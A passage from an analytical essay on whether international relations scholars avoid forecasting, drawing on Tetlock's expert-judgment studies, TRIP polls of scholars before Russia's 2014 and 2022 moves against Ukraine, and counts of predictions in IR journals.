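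(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36

When events surprised them, foxes lowered their confidence by an average of about 59 percent of the required amount and hedgehogs by about 19 percent. In this example, the fox would end up about 54 percent confident in her view and the hedgehog about 72 percent. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Individual hedgehogs made large errors, but in different directions, so averaging cancelled much of the error. A discipline of hedgehogs who disagree could therefore produce a decent collective forecast if somebody collected and averaged their numerical estimates.

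Foxes did badly in one exercise that bears on the proposal by Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber that scholars should write scenarios instead of predictions. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give a probability to each way it might happen, with different combinations of election results, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for foxes, because people who can easily imagine how something might happen find each version plausible. Even after Tetlock had them adjust the numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were only as accurate as the hedgehogs'. Spelling out a path had the opposite effect in the Israeli-Palestinian scenarios, but without probabilities there was no way to check for this error.

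Hedgehogs predicted too much change more often than foxes did, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people in general overpredict change over short periods. The failure of 1989 was the opposite, a large change that almost nobody expected. A scholar who responded to it by expecting upheavals everywhere would probably have scored worse.

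### "I was almost right"

In 1988, Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union about its future. Many of them thought that nobody could drive the Communist Party from power by 1993, or even by 1998. It lost power in 1991. When Tetlock questioned them again, those who had been confident that the party would keep power were especially likely to say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. They said it would have worked if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk, or if officers had obeyed orders to use force against civilians.

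Tetlock named this defence in the title of a 1998 article, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". In his presidential address to the International Studies Association, *One without the Other?*, Gleditsch (2022) cites it as a common habit among experts on world politics, who accept an alternative history when it protects their forecast. Other experts said they were only early and the event would still come. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was safer than missing it.

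Any of these defences can be true. The coup might have succeeded, and Amalrik, who gave the Soviet Union until 1984, was wrong by only seven years. But experts made these defences for their own failed forecasts and almost never for their rivals'. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for the experts' excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, which made it hard to persuade them that they had anything to explain.

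Jason Collins picks out Tetlock's remark that experts who began the study thinking they were good forecasters sounded, by the end, like radical sceptics about whether forecasting was worth doing. The common account attributes this reaction to a whole discipline after 1989; in the study, individuals reacted this way soon after being shown their own errors. But these were anonymous volunteers explaining themselves to a psychologist, and they may have dropped the argument as soon as the interview was over. The study has no data on whether any of them later turned down a colleague's manuscript for containing a forecast.

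### Looking 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a small number of people about events much further in the future. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the results. Thirteen forecasters answered in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four answered in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine people who had written about secession, civil war or border disputes.

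The experts gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years Tetlock asked whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. He chose these subjects because borders and nuclear status change rarely and for reasons that scholars partly understand. It would be hopeless to predict who will be president of the United States in 25 years, and too easy to predict whether Iceland will build a bomb. The paper compares a good long-range forecaster to an engineer who can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can use the slope, soil and foundations to judge how fast the risk grows.

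The table gives average Brier scores. The last two rows for each subject are for mechanical rules. One always forecasts the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known at the time, and the other always predicts no change.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
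| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Expertise improved forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and it helped more at 10 and 25 years than at 5. Specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. The other forecasters' averages were 52 and 13 percent. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from better distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. When specialists put a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others.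 One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did in 2006.

Specialists had no advantage on border questions. Both groups still beat the mechanical rules, unlike most experts in the 2005 book. But their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions as the forecasts reached further into the future. This may be because building a bomb depends on physics and engineering, which people understand much better than the causes of secession.

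Forecasters in both subjects also had to work out how risk accumulates. If the chance of an event in one period is f and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

At a constant rate, a 20 percent risk over 5 years becomes 36 percent over 10 and 67 percent over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their later numbers too little to match a constant rate, and the nuclear specialists came closest to matching it.

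The sample was small, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of 10 percent, too coarse for rare events, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. The nuclear result rests on only three countries, two of which appear in both the 1988 and 1997 questions, but it holds up when Tetlock and his co-authors drop the easy cases and compare the groups on those three alone. Sceptics can still say that Tetlock picked slow-moving subjects in a quiet period, and he and his co-authors agree that he did. He asked about borders only in 1997, too late to test forecasts of the break-up of the Soviet Union and of Yugoslavia, the kind of event that started the argument.

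A single catastrophe could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, even if their estimates had been more reasonable at the time. Their average Brier score across the 10-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

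### The chimpanzee in public

People who cited *Expert Political Judgment* remembered its comparison of experts to a chimpanzee, but few mentioned the undergraduates or the differences between subjects. "Barely better than chance" became "no better" and sometimes "worse". The abstract of *Putting political experts to the test*, a 2010 article in the journal *Critical Review*, has experts underperforming even random chance. Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers eager to expose false expertise "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". Their two named examples are Michael Gove, the British politician who used the book in 2016 to cast doubt on experts who opposed leaving the European Union, and Jacqueline Stevens, a political scientist.

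Stevens published *Political Scientists Are Lousy Forecasters* in *The New York Times* on June 24, 2012. The House of Representatives had just voted to stop the National Science Foundation from funding political science, and she thought much of this money had been wasted. She used Tetlock's results to argue that research aimed at political prediction was "doomed to fail", at least if the goal was to beat a dart-throwing chimp. Her leading example was the Soviet collapse, and she quoted Gaddis's charge that no approach to IR had predicted it. Her article thus used both pieces of evidence that the common account relies on, the forecasting failure of 1989 and Tetlock's scores, to argue against funding forecasts.

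Political scientists answered Stevens's op-ed within days. *Dart-Throwing Chimps and Op-Eds* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected that Tetlock had tested experts' opinions, not research, and that most of those experts were not academic political scientists. It added that simple models usually beat experts because people are bad at turning what they know into probabilities. One such model predicted 75 percent of Supreme Court cases correctly, compared with 59 percent for law professors. Social Science Space's *Why the Stevens Op-Ed is Wrong* (2012) granted that politics is messier than statistics can capture, but denied that this was a reason to stop funding statistical work.

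The critics had the stronger case. Tetlock's evidence is strong on what he measured, which was the average accuracy of particular people on defined questions, mostly over a few years. He did not show that forecasting is impossible. The statistical models in his own study did much better than the experts, and he and his colleagues write that the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years. The scores also cannot show that a theory is false, because experts forecast with a mixture of theory, news and intuition, and a person can draw a bad probability from a sound theory or a good one from a wrong theory. They are weak evidence about IR in particular, because scholars of world politics were only some of the 284 experts.

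The replies to Stevens show two different attitudes to forecasting. The Monkey Cage defended the discipline partly by saying that predictive success is not the gold standard for social science. Scholars who believe this have less reason to forecast, or to reward others for it. The next day, *Who needs experts to forecast international politics?* (Horowitz 2012) called it "simply wrong" to read Tetlock as saying that experts know nothing. Horowitz, an IR scholar, had joined the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament run by the American intelligence agencies. He reported early signs, from a small number of questions, that experts revised their forecasts faster than educated members of the public when events changed, and he asked readers to sign up as forecasters.

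## What IR scholars said before two Russian interventions

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project, based at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, polls IR scholars. It tries to contact everyone in the United States who works in a university political science department or policy school and teaches or studies issues that cross borders. Since 2014 it has sent them short "snap polls" during crises, and two of these went out shortly before Russia used force against Ukraine.

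### February 2014

The first snap poll opened on the evening of Monday, February 24, 2014, two days after Ukraine's parliament removed the pro-Russian president, and closed at midnight on Thursday. Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues (2014) report in *TRIP Snap Poll I* that TRIP contacted 2,805 scholars and 908 replied. One question was "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?" Of the 905 who answered, 126 (14 percent) said yes, 520 (57 percent) said no and 259 (29 percent) did not know. On Friday, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol in Crimea, and in March Russia annexed the peninsula.

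Maliniak and colleagues point out that American intelligence had missed it too. On the Wednesday of the poll, officials told CNN they saw no immediate sign of Russian preparations for an attack. But the scholars' answers to another question make their miss look worse. TRIP asked whether international attention to the Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia, had restrained Russia from getting more involved, and 501 people said yes. The Games had ended the day before the poll opened. So at least 375 people (501 minus the 126 who expected an intervention) thought this attention had restrained Russia, yet did not predict an intervention once the Games were over.

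TRIP also asked what Ukraine would look like in six months. The most common answer, at 39 percent, was violence or protests short of civil war; 2 percent chose civil war. By late August the Ukrainian army was fighting Russian-backed separatists in the east, though people still dispute whether to call that a civil war.

An analysis on the political science site Good Authority used TRIP's data to compare groups of scholars. Those at the 25 top-ranked institutions were the least likely to foresee the intervention. Liberals, meaning scholars who expect trade, law and institutions to restrain states, also did badly. Realists did better, and scholars who belonged to no school of thought did slightly better still. The analyst, who had also got it wrong, warned that the groups were small and that anyone who predicts military intervention in every crisis would have got this one right.

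### The winter of 2021–22

TRIP's sixteenth snap poll ran from December 16, 2021 to January 31, 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24. Of the 4,798 scholars contacted, 760 answered at least one question (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). About half got questions on Russia and Ukraine, and the rest got the same questions about China and Taiwan. The first group was asked whether, in the next year, Russia would "use military force against Ukrainian military forces", or against "additional parts of the territory of Ukraine where it is not currently operating". Of the 378 who answered, 211 (56 percent) said yes, 76 (20 percent) said no and 91 (24 percent) did not know.

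Almost three in four of the scholars who gave a definite answer were right, but they had more information than in 2014. *The Washington Post* had reported on December 3 that American intelligence expected an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and by January President Biden was publicly predicting an attack. In both years, the scholars' most common answer matched what American officials were saying, so they could have done better the second time without any improvement in their own judgment. In *Poll*, their *Foreign Policy* article on the results, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022) note that the answers barely changed from week to week and conclude that daily headlines had little influence. However, the *Post* published its story almost two weeks before the poll opened, so it could have influenced the answers from the start.

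### Regional specialists and the rest

TRIP published enough detail to compare regional specialists with other scholars on both Ukraine questions and on a Taiwan question that it repeated in March 2022. The right answer to the Taiwan question was "no", because China did not attack Taiwan in the following year.

| Question | Right answer | Specialists who got it right | Others who got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
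| Russian intervention in Ukraine (2014) | Yes | 13% | 14% |
| Russian force against Ukraine (2021–22) | Yes | 60% | 58% |
| Chinese force against Taiwan (March 2022) | No | 82% | 68% |

For 2014, the report gives the number of specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe as 27, but its percentages cannot come from 27 people. They fit 103 people, of whom 13 said yes, 60 said no and 30 did not know. Good Authority's analysis found that specialists did slightly better than their colleagues, probably because it sorted people differently. A difference of a point or two means nothing in a group this small, or in the 2021–22 comparison, which included only 60 specialists.

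The Taiwan gap is too large to be luck. *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) includes answers from 170 scholars with expertise on East Asia. Much of their lead came from answering "do not know" less often, 14 percent of the time against 24 percent for others. Regional knowledge may help people rule out a war more than it helps them foresee one, but three questions are too few to establish that. Scholars of international security had a clearer advantage on Ukraine in 2021–22, with 62 percent of those with deep expertise saying yes, compared with 51 percent of other respondents.

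### What experts published

Public forecasts looked worse than the poll. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii 2023) surveyed what academics and think-tank analysts wrote, mostly in English, between late 2021 and the invasion, and found that they overwhelmingly considered an all-out invasion improbable. Most of the forecasts relied on the argument that President Putin would not invade because he could see that a long war, an occupation Russia could not manage and severe sanctions would threaten his regime's hold on power.

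The experts were right about the losses an invasion would bring but misjudged how Putin would weigh them. Suppose, for example, that control of Ukraine is worth 100 to a leader. An analyst gives an invasion a 30 percent chance of success and expects losses of 60, so she calculates its value as 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −30 and predicts peace. The leader does the same calculation with his own estimates, a 90 percent chance of success and losses of 20. He gets 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 and attacks.

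Driedger and Polianskii call the leader's error misplaced certainty, and cite reports that Russian officials told the leadership what it wanted to hear. The second cause they give is that the regime had grown steadily more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s. Little evidence of either cause was available before the invasion, and much research suggested that Russian leaders put their own survival first and tried to limit the risks of using force. Driedger and Polianskii had also considered a full-scale invasion unlikely, for much the same reasons as others did.

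Driedger and Polianskii also conclude that the better forecasts were more guarded and weighed several causes, which they compare to the success of Tetlock's foxes. The finding about guarded forecasts is almost true by definition, because among people who lean the wrong way, those who lean least are closest to the truth. They also chose prominent forecasts rather than a random sample, and they do not give a count. Russia Matters' *Parsing the Evidence*, written before the invasion, described analysts as split and summarized two who thought an invasion likely and two who did not.

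Scholars also made predictions on Twitter. Miller (2024), in *Registering Theory-Based Predictions in Political Science*, took a list of 1,236 political scientists with accounts and selected 82 whose profiles mentioned security or Europe. Their tweets between January 1 and February 23, 2022 included 96 with predictive content about the invasion. About 43 of these (45 percent) were direct predictions, so some of the specialists were willing to forecast under their own names. Another 26 percent were policy advice or assessments that implied a prediction, and 29 percent judged earlier predictions. Miller did not score the tweets for accuracy.

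### Had the field failed again?

In *How did the IR community get Russia/Ukraine so wrong?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) suggested grading the IR community 2 or 2.5 out of 10 and compared its failure to predict the war to its failure to predict the Soviet collapse. His evidence was a handful of examples and a web search for people who had predicted the war, which turned up the realist John Mearsheimer, a retired Russian general and a blind psychic. He offered a version of forecasting aversion as one possible explanation, in which IR scholars make fewer bold predictions than pundits do because they are protecting their academic reputations.

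A reader then sent Cowen the TRIP poll, in which most respondents had been right. *Taiwan News* went further and wrote that the poll had predicted Russia's invasion a month before it happened. In *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, Cowen objected that a limited Russian operation would also have counted as a "yes", and that TRIP had never asked about a full-scale invasion. He judged the regional specialists to be well behind two *Washington Post* reporters.

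Cowen was right about the wording. Russia had backed a war in eastern Ukraine since 2014, so a scholar who answered "yes" could reasonably have expected only a small advance there. TRIP's team didn't make this distinction when it wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the experts seemed to consider an invasion more likely than not. But the answers don't justify Cowen's low grade either, because a scholar who expected the full invasion would also have had to answer "yes." The wording may also explain why most polled scholars expected force while most published experts expected no invasion, since one person could hold both views.

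Cowen's point about reputations may also explain why the published forecasts were worse than the private ones. Scholars who expected war may have kept quiet for fear of being wrong. Testing this would require asking the same people the same question in private and in public, which neither TRIP nor Driedger and Polianskii did.

*The Russia-Ukraine War*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the attack as foreseen but finds that leading experts badly misjudged the two armies' strength.

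### What a yes-or-no answer hides

If a hundred scholars all think there is a 45 percent chance of an invasion, they will all say no when asked for a yes or no, and the discipline will seem to have failed completely when the invasion comes. At 55 percent they would all say yes and seem to have foreseen it, though their Brier scores would be only modestly better, at 0.20 instead of 0.30. The real respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and the 56 percent who said yes in 2021–22 do not amount to a 56 percent chance of war.

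TRIP asked respondents how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average on Russia was about 6.3. But it published only the totals, so readers can't compare the confidence of those who were right with that of those who were wrong. At least 78 of the people who rated their confidence had answered "do not know", and it is unclear what they were confident about.

Judging which forecasts were right is also difficult. In 2019, two of TRIP's student assistants reviewed earlier polls and disagreed about the finding that 64 percent of scholars in 2015 expected Iran to comply with inspections under its nuclear agreement. Scanlon (2019), in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*, counted the forecast as a miss because Iran had refused inspectors access to some sites. Four months later, Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, counted it as a success because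 inspectors still considered Iran compliant. Both gave scholars credit for expecting no violent confrontation in the South China Sea within five years, although the five years were not yet over and the 72 percent they cited included people who had put the chance at exactly half. Neither mentioned the scholars' clearest miss, which was their answers to the 2014 question on Russian intervention.

Donovan also looked at forecasts of war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea within ten years. On average, 58 percent of scholars rated their confidence at 6 or higher, and those who saw no chance of war were among the most confident.

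Two events would be little evidence of scholars' forecasting skill, even with better questions. A scholar who always expects Russia to attack would have been right in both 2014 and 2022.

### Scholars who answer when asked

In 2014, 71 percent of those who responded to the Russia question answered yes or no. In 2021–22, 76 percent did, even though they could choose "do not know". Most also chose policies for the United States to adopt if Russia attacked, and 90 percent of those who did favoured sanctions. Gleditsch argues that such advice is itself a prediction, because it assumes that a policy will have certain consequences.

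Scholars who dislike forecasting may have ignored the polls. Only 16 percent of those contacted in 2021–22 took part, and TRIP's checks on rank, gender and type of university cannot detect a difference in attitudes to prediction. Constructivists, who study how ideas and norms shape what states want, seem somewhat reluctant to forecast. In 2014 they often chose "don't know", and Good Authority remarks that they sometimes disapprove of social science's attempts to predict. Some scholars object on principle, such as Schenk (2022), who argued after the invasion in *Why did so many Russia experts get Putin wrong?* that predicting Putin's decisions is not the job of social science.

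In March 2022, TRIP asked 866 scholars to rate the likelihood of various Russian actions from 0 to 10. Nearly everyone rated strikes on Ukrainian cities, but 30 percent skipped the item on nuclear weapons against NATO countries. Many probably left the scale untouched because they saw no chance of it happening, not because they were reluctant to forecast. When TRIP asked them to assume that NATO had imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine, only 14 percent skipped the item, and people unwilling to forecast nuclear war should have skipped it both times. More than 700 scholars later answered questions about the probability of Russian nuclear use in Ukraine, according to Good Authority's *Would Russia use nuclear weapons in Ukraine?* (2024).

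The polls are therefore evidence against a general unwillingness to make forecasts, at least among scholars who take part in them, but they don't rule out a reluctance to publish forecasts. TRIP reports only group totals, so a wrong answer doesn't damage a scholar's reputation. A signed forecast can, and Miller concedes that the credibility lost through a wrong prediction may outweigh the professional gain from a right one. Slow academic publishing can also keep forecasts out of journals. Driedger and Polianskii give this as the reason they found far more short reports and media statements than peer-reviewed articles about the coming invasion. The build-up lasted only a few months, too short a time for most manuscripts to get through review.

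## What IR journals have published about the future

Scholars can answer a snap poll without anyone's permission, but to publish a forecast in a journal they need the approval of an editor and two or three reviewers. If the events of 1989–91 made editors and reviewers wary of forecasts, the contents of the journals should show it. Researchers in Moscow have twice counted the predictions in leading IR journals. Miller, who collected scholars' tweets about the invasion of Ukraine, then examined the predictions from the larger count to see how many anyone could check.

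### Counting predictions

Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues (2018) made the first count in *Академические практики прогнозирования в международных отношениях* ("Academic practices of forecasting in international relations"). They wanted to know whether the field had followed the advice of Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber to write scenarios. They searched eight leading journals from 2006 to 2015 for a list of words that signal a claim about the future, keeping only authors who had published there at least twice. The search produced 172 articles, of which they kept 160. At least two people coded each article, and a third settled any disagreements.

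They sorted the predictions into weak and strong. A weak prediction is about what makes an outcome more likely in general, and a strong one is about particular actors in a particular situation. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright made a weak prediction when they studied sanctions between 1960 and 1997 and concluded that they destabilize dictators who depend on personal patronage but do little against military or single-party regimes. They did not say what would happen to any particular dictator. Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind made a strong one in 2010, when they wrote that broad sanctions would put little pressure on North Korea's Kim Jong Il because he would shift the hardship onto the population. Threatening his supply of hard currency and luxury goods would work better, they argued, because he used them to buy the loyalty of his elite. This prediction was conditional and had no date.

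Fewer than 10 percent of the articles made a strong prediction. Fewer than 2 percent, at most three articles, gave a time period.

Fomin, Kokarev and a larger team published *International Studies in an Unpredictable World* (2021), which applied a similar distinction to far more articles. The articles came from a database kept by TRIP, the project that runs the snap polls, and the team added its own coding for predictions. According to Miller, they counted an article as predictive only if its key findings included statements about the future. Of 5,559 articles published between 1992 and 2014, 817 qualified. Predictive articles became more common over the period, but the share about concrete situations stayed small, and most of those came from a niche with specialized themes and aims.

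Miller used the team's data to narrow the 817 articles to 27, which he read himself. He considered a prediction falsifiable if it specified a time frame, measurable outcomes and causes, and the cases it applied to.

| | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Leading IR journals, 1992–2014 | 5,559 | 100% |
| With a prediction | 817 | 14.7% |
| Predicting events | 201 | 3.6% |
| Predicting events within a stated period | 27 | 0.5% |
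| With a falsifiable prediction | 12 | 0.2% |

That is about one article every two years across all the journals, even though Miller gave authors the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases.

These figures could reflect an aversion to dated forecasts, but they don't show an aversion to the future in general, since the journals published more than 600 articles whose predictions were not about events. Many of these probably resemble the sanctions study, whose claim has the "if X, then Y" form that Ray and Russett considered properly scientific. Ray and Russett defended that standard in reply to Gaddis, so the argument over 1989 may have helped to entrench it.

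The rise in predictive articles is also hard to interpret, because part of it may reflect a change in vocabulary. Statisticians use "predict" for any relationship they estimate, including those in old data. Quantitative methods were the most common approach in the 2018 sample, and TRIP's data show statistical work becoming more common in the journals generally.

Both counts also leave out the magazines where IR scholars publish some of their boldest forecasts. TRIP excluded *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* because neither is peer-reviewed, though both ranked above some of the included journals for influence (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, *International Relations in the US Academy*, 2011). In 1993, *Foreign Affairs* published Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations?*, probably the best-known IR forecast of the decade. Huntington expected the main conflicts after the Cold War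 to be between civilizations, such as Islam and the West. Gleditsch believes the forecast was wrong, because he and Erik Gartzke found much more conflict within civilizations than between them. He still admires Huntington for making it in advance. Huntington dismissed an attempt by Russett and two colleagues to test the argument, and people still disagree about whether Huntington was right.

### Eighteen right out of twenty-three

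In the 12 articles, Miller found 23 predictions that he could plausibly mark as correct or incorrect. Eighteen of them (78 percent) were correct. He cites this figure as evidence against the view that human behavior is too complex to predict.

The 78 percent success rate is weak evidence, because a success rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Miller concedes that the rate would be inflated if authors chose cases that were easy to predict. In Tetlock's long-range study, a rule that always forecast "no change" was right about 88 percent of the time on which countries would become nuclear powers within 25 years, and about 77 percent on border changes. Someone who knows nothing about politics can therefore score near or above 78 percent if the questions concern rare events.

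The sample is also tiny. Several of the 23 predictions came from the same articles and presumably relied on the same theories, so they are not independent. Even if they were, the 95 percent range for the true success rate would run from about 58 to 90 percent. Other predictions had not yet come due. In the 27 articles that gave a time frame, the median event was eight years after publication and the most distant was 78 years after.

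Even explicit forecasts can be hard to score. Gleditsch describes a 2008 bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Raphael Franck on whether terrorism and riots would kill more than 500 people in France over the next ten years. They had not agreed on what counted as a death from terrorism or rioting. Caplan counted 256 deaths from terrorism and none from riots. Franck got past 500 by including people killed by the French police and the victims of a Germanwings flight that the co-pilot had deliberately crashed in France.

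### No baseline from before 1989

The larger count begins in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, so it cannot show whether the share of articles containing predictions, 15 percent, is higher or lower than during the Cold War. It also misses the first wave of forecasts about the world after the Cold War, including Mearsheimer's 1990 forecast.

TRIP's database goes back to 1980, but it doesn't supply the missing figures because its coders don't record predictions. *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) lists what they do record about each article, such as its theory, methods, region and subject. The coders also mark which historical periods an article covers, but the last option is "September 11, 2001 to present", so an article about the world in 2040 would look the same in these data as one about the present.

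Researchers could fill the gap. One release of the database contains 7,792 articles from 1980 to 2014. If the 5,559 articles came from that release, about 2,200 from 1980 to 1991 are left. TRIP's coders need 12 to 15 minutes per article, so having two people code every article would take about a thousand hours in total, and probably less if they recorded only predictions. Hoving's *Matt Ribar* describes a precedent for this kind of before-and-after comparison, in which an undergraduate at William & Mary combined TRIP's data for 1980–2012 with interviews to test whether four major world events had changed the discipline.

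TRIP found that 12 percent of articles in the leading journals from 1980 to 2007 made explicit recommendations to policymakers, and that such articles became less common over time. Predictive articles became more common during much of the same period, which suggests that the amount of policy advice is a poor measure of scholars' willingness to discuss the future, even though advice implies a prediction. Scholars may have advised governments less often for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

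### Forecasting research before and after the Wall fell

Some IR scholars tried to make forecasting a research field in the 1970s. Ward, in *Can We Predict Politics?* (2016), traces the effort to Jeffrey Milstein, a graduate student at Stanford in the mid-1960s. Milstein collected figures on the Vietnam War, including troop numbers, bombing sorties, casualties, defections and political support for the war in the United States and South Vietnam. He estimated how these affected one another and used the results in a computer simulation to predict how the war would escalate. His book came out in 1974, the same year Nazli Choucri published *Forecasting in International Relations*, an article promoting forecasting research. Herman Weil, who worked in defense consulting, also called for more forecasting that year. Choucri and Thomas Robinson edited a volume on the subject in 1978.

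A decade before the Berlin Wall opened, scholars were already debating what a scientific forecast could be and raising methodological doubts. In 1979, *International Studies Quarterly* published John Freeman and Brian Job's *Scientific Forecasts in International Relations*, subtitled "Problems of Definition and Epistemology".

Ward writes that the field later lost or abandoned most of this work. Of the works he names, seven date from 1974 to 1979, only two from the 1980s, three from 1996 to 1999, and dozens from 2000 onward. This is one specialist's selection, and he wasn't trying to date the decline. But if it is roughly representative, interest dropped around 1980, when the Soviet Union still looked secure, so the end of the Cold War can't have caused the drop, though it might have kept interest low for a few more years.

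Journals handle forecasts awkwardly, as one of the works from the 1990s shows. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla predicted what was likely to happen in the Gulf War of 1991, but his article did not appear until 1996. Ward cannot find or remember any other published prediction of that war, and notes that this one took a while to publish. Slow review could explain the delay just as well as hostile review could.

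Meanwhile, the fall of the Berlin Wall prompted more forecasts. *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* reviewed, after fourteen years, articles that had tried to anticipate the new international system. It compared the predictions of neorealists, who follow Waltz, with those of constructivists. The two schools disagreed about whether other states would band together against the United States, whether new great powers would rise and how much conflict there would be. The review found the constructivists more accurate on all three. A reviewer writing today, after the rise of China and the war in Ukraine, would probably rate the neorealists higher. For the question of aversion, which school was right matters less than that scholars made these forecasts so soon after a famous failure, and that journals such as *International Security* published them. Gleditsch also dates the first serious attempts to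 predict conflict risks worldwide to the early 1990s.

The evidence of forecasting after 1989 has limits. Mearsheimer and Waltz were among the best-known scholars in the field, and editors may have given them freedom they denied younger authors. Wariness of forecasting could also have taken years to form, as scholars who read Gaddis as students became reviewers.

Some writers state the causal claim outright. In the introduction to *Predicting International Affairs*, an article for Australian readers, Charles Miller (not the Andrew Miller of the article counts) writes that IR theorists tried to distance the discipline from prophecy because most predictions about great events had proved inaccurate. His examples are the fall of the Soviet Union, the attacks of September 11, the financial crisis and the Arab Spring. He offers no data on what theorists did after any of these events, and even if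 he is right, the Soviet collapse would be only one of four causes.

### Gleditsch's testimony

Gleditsch gave his presidential address to the International Studies Association on March 31, 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. He described his colleagues' attitude to prediction as ambiguous, because many like to argue that their work helps people understand the future but are deeply reluctant to let anyone score their theories on how well they predict it.

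He also claimed that grant applications focused on predictions about the future "tend to have a particularly hard time", and that current trends in social science favor "post-diction", the explanation of something that has already happened. He added that post-diction may be a good way to get into a prestigious journal, even when the findings are much the same as those of earlier studies.

Funders are eager for policy-relevant research. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, for example, asked applicants to plan for their research's effects on the economy and society. Gleditsch mainly argued that scholars cannot offer policy advice while refusing to predict, and that if predicting is hard, so is giving good advice.

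He proposed dividing a policy debate into four questions: what the objective is, what the options are, what each option would lead to, and how to weigh the results against each other. Research can help most with the third question, which calls for a prediction, but researchers have no special authority over what a society should want.

Many scholars recommended sanctions on Russia that spring. Two of them might disagree because one wants to change Moscow's behavior and the other wants to punish it. Or they might share a goal but disagree about whether the costs would reach the people who make decisions, or whether high energy prices would weaken Western governments' willingness to continue. If each states her recommendation as a prediction, with its assumptions and her confidence in them, readers can see why the two disagree.

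Gleditsch thought forecasters could also learn from policy work. A forecast is often more useful if it shows how much one factor matters, even if a more complicated model would be slightly more accurate. His example was Netflix, which held a competition for the best film recommendation algorithm and then declined to use the winner because it was too complicated. He wanted forecasters to explain their results to people without statistical training. He also wanted them to predict leaders' decisions from what those leaders know and believe at the time, instead of treating human choice as a reason to give up.

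His testimony deserves weight because he had led the field's main association. But he advocates forecasting, has published forecasts of conflict himself, and gave no figures on grants or rejections. He is also not independent of Ward, who supervised his doctorate and to whom he dedicated the address. Applications about the future might fail more often because they are riskier or less well designed. His claims support the idea that gatekeepers are unenthusiastic about forecasts, but he doesn't trace this to 1989. He mentions Gaddis as one scholar who used a failure of prediction to criticize approaches he disliked.

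### Other reasons to avoid the future

Gleditsch suggests that prestigious journals favor the past partly because of the fashion for causal identification, meaning methods for separating causes from correlations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether falling incomes cause civil war. She can't just compare rich and poor countries, because they differ in too many other ways and war itself makes countries poorer. So she looks for an event such as a drought, which cuts farmers' incomes for reasons unrelated to politics, and checks whether fighting became more common afterwards. This can be convincing, but it works only for events that have already happened. These methods spread through political science mainly after 2000, so they could explain why the journals favor the past today even if the Cold War were still going on.

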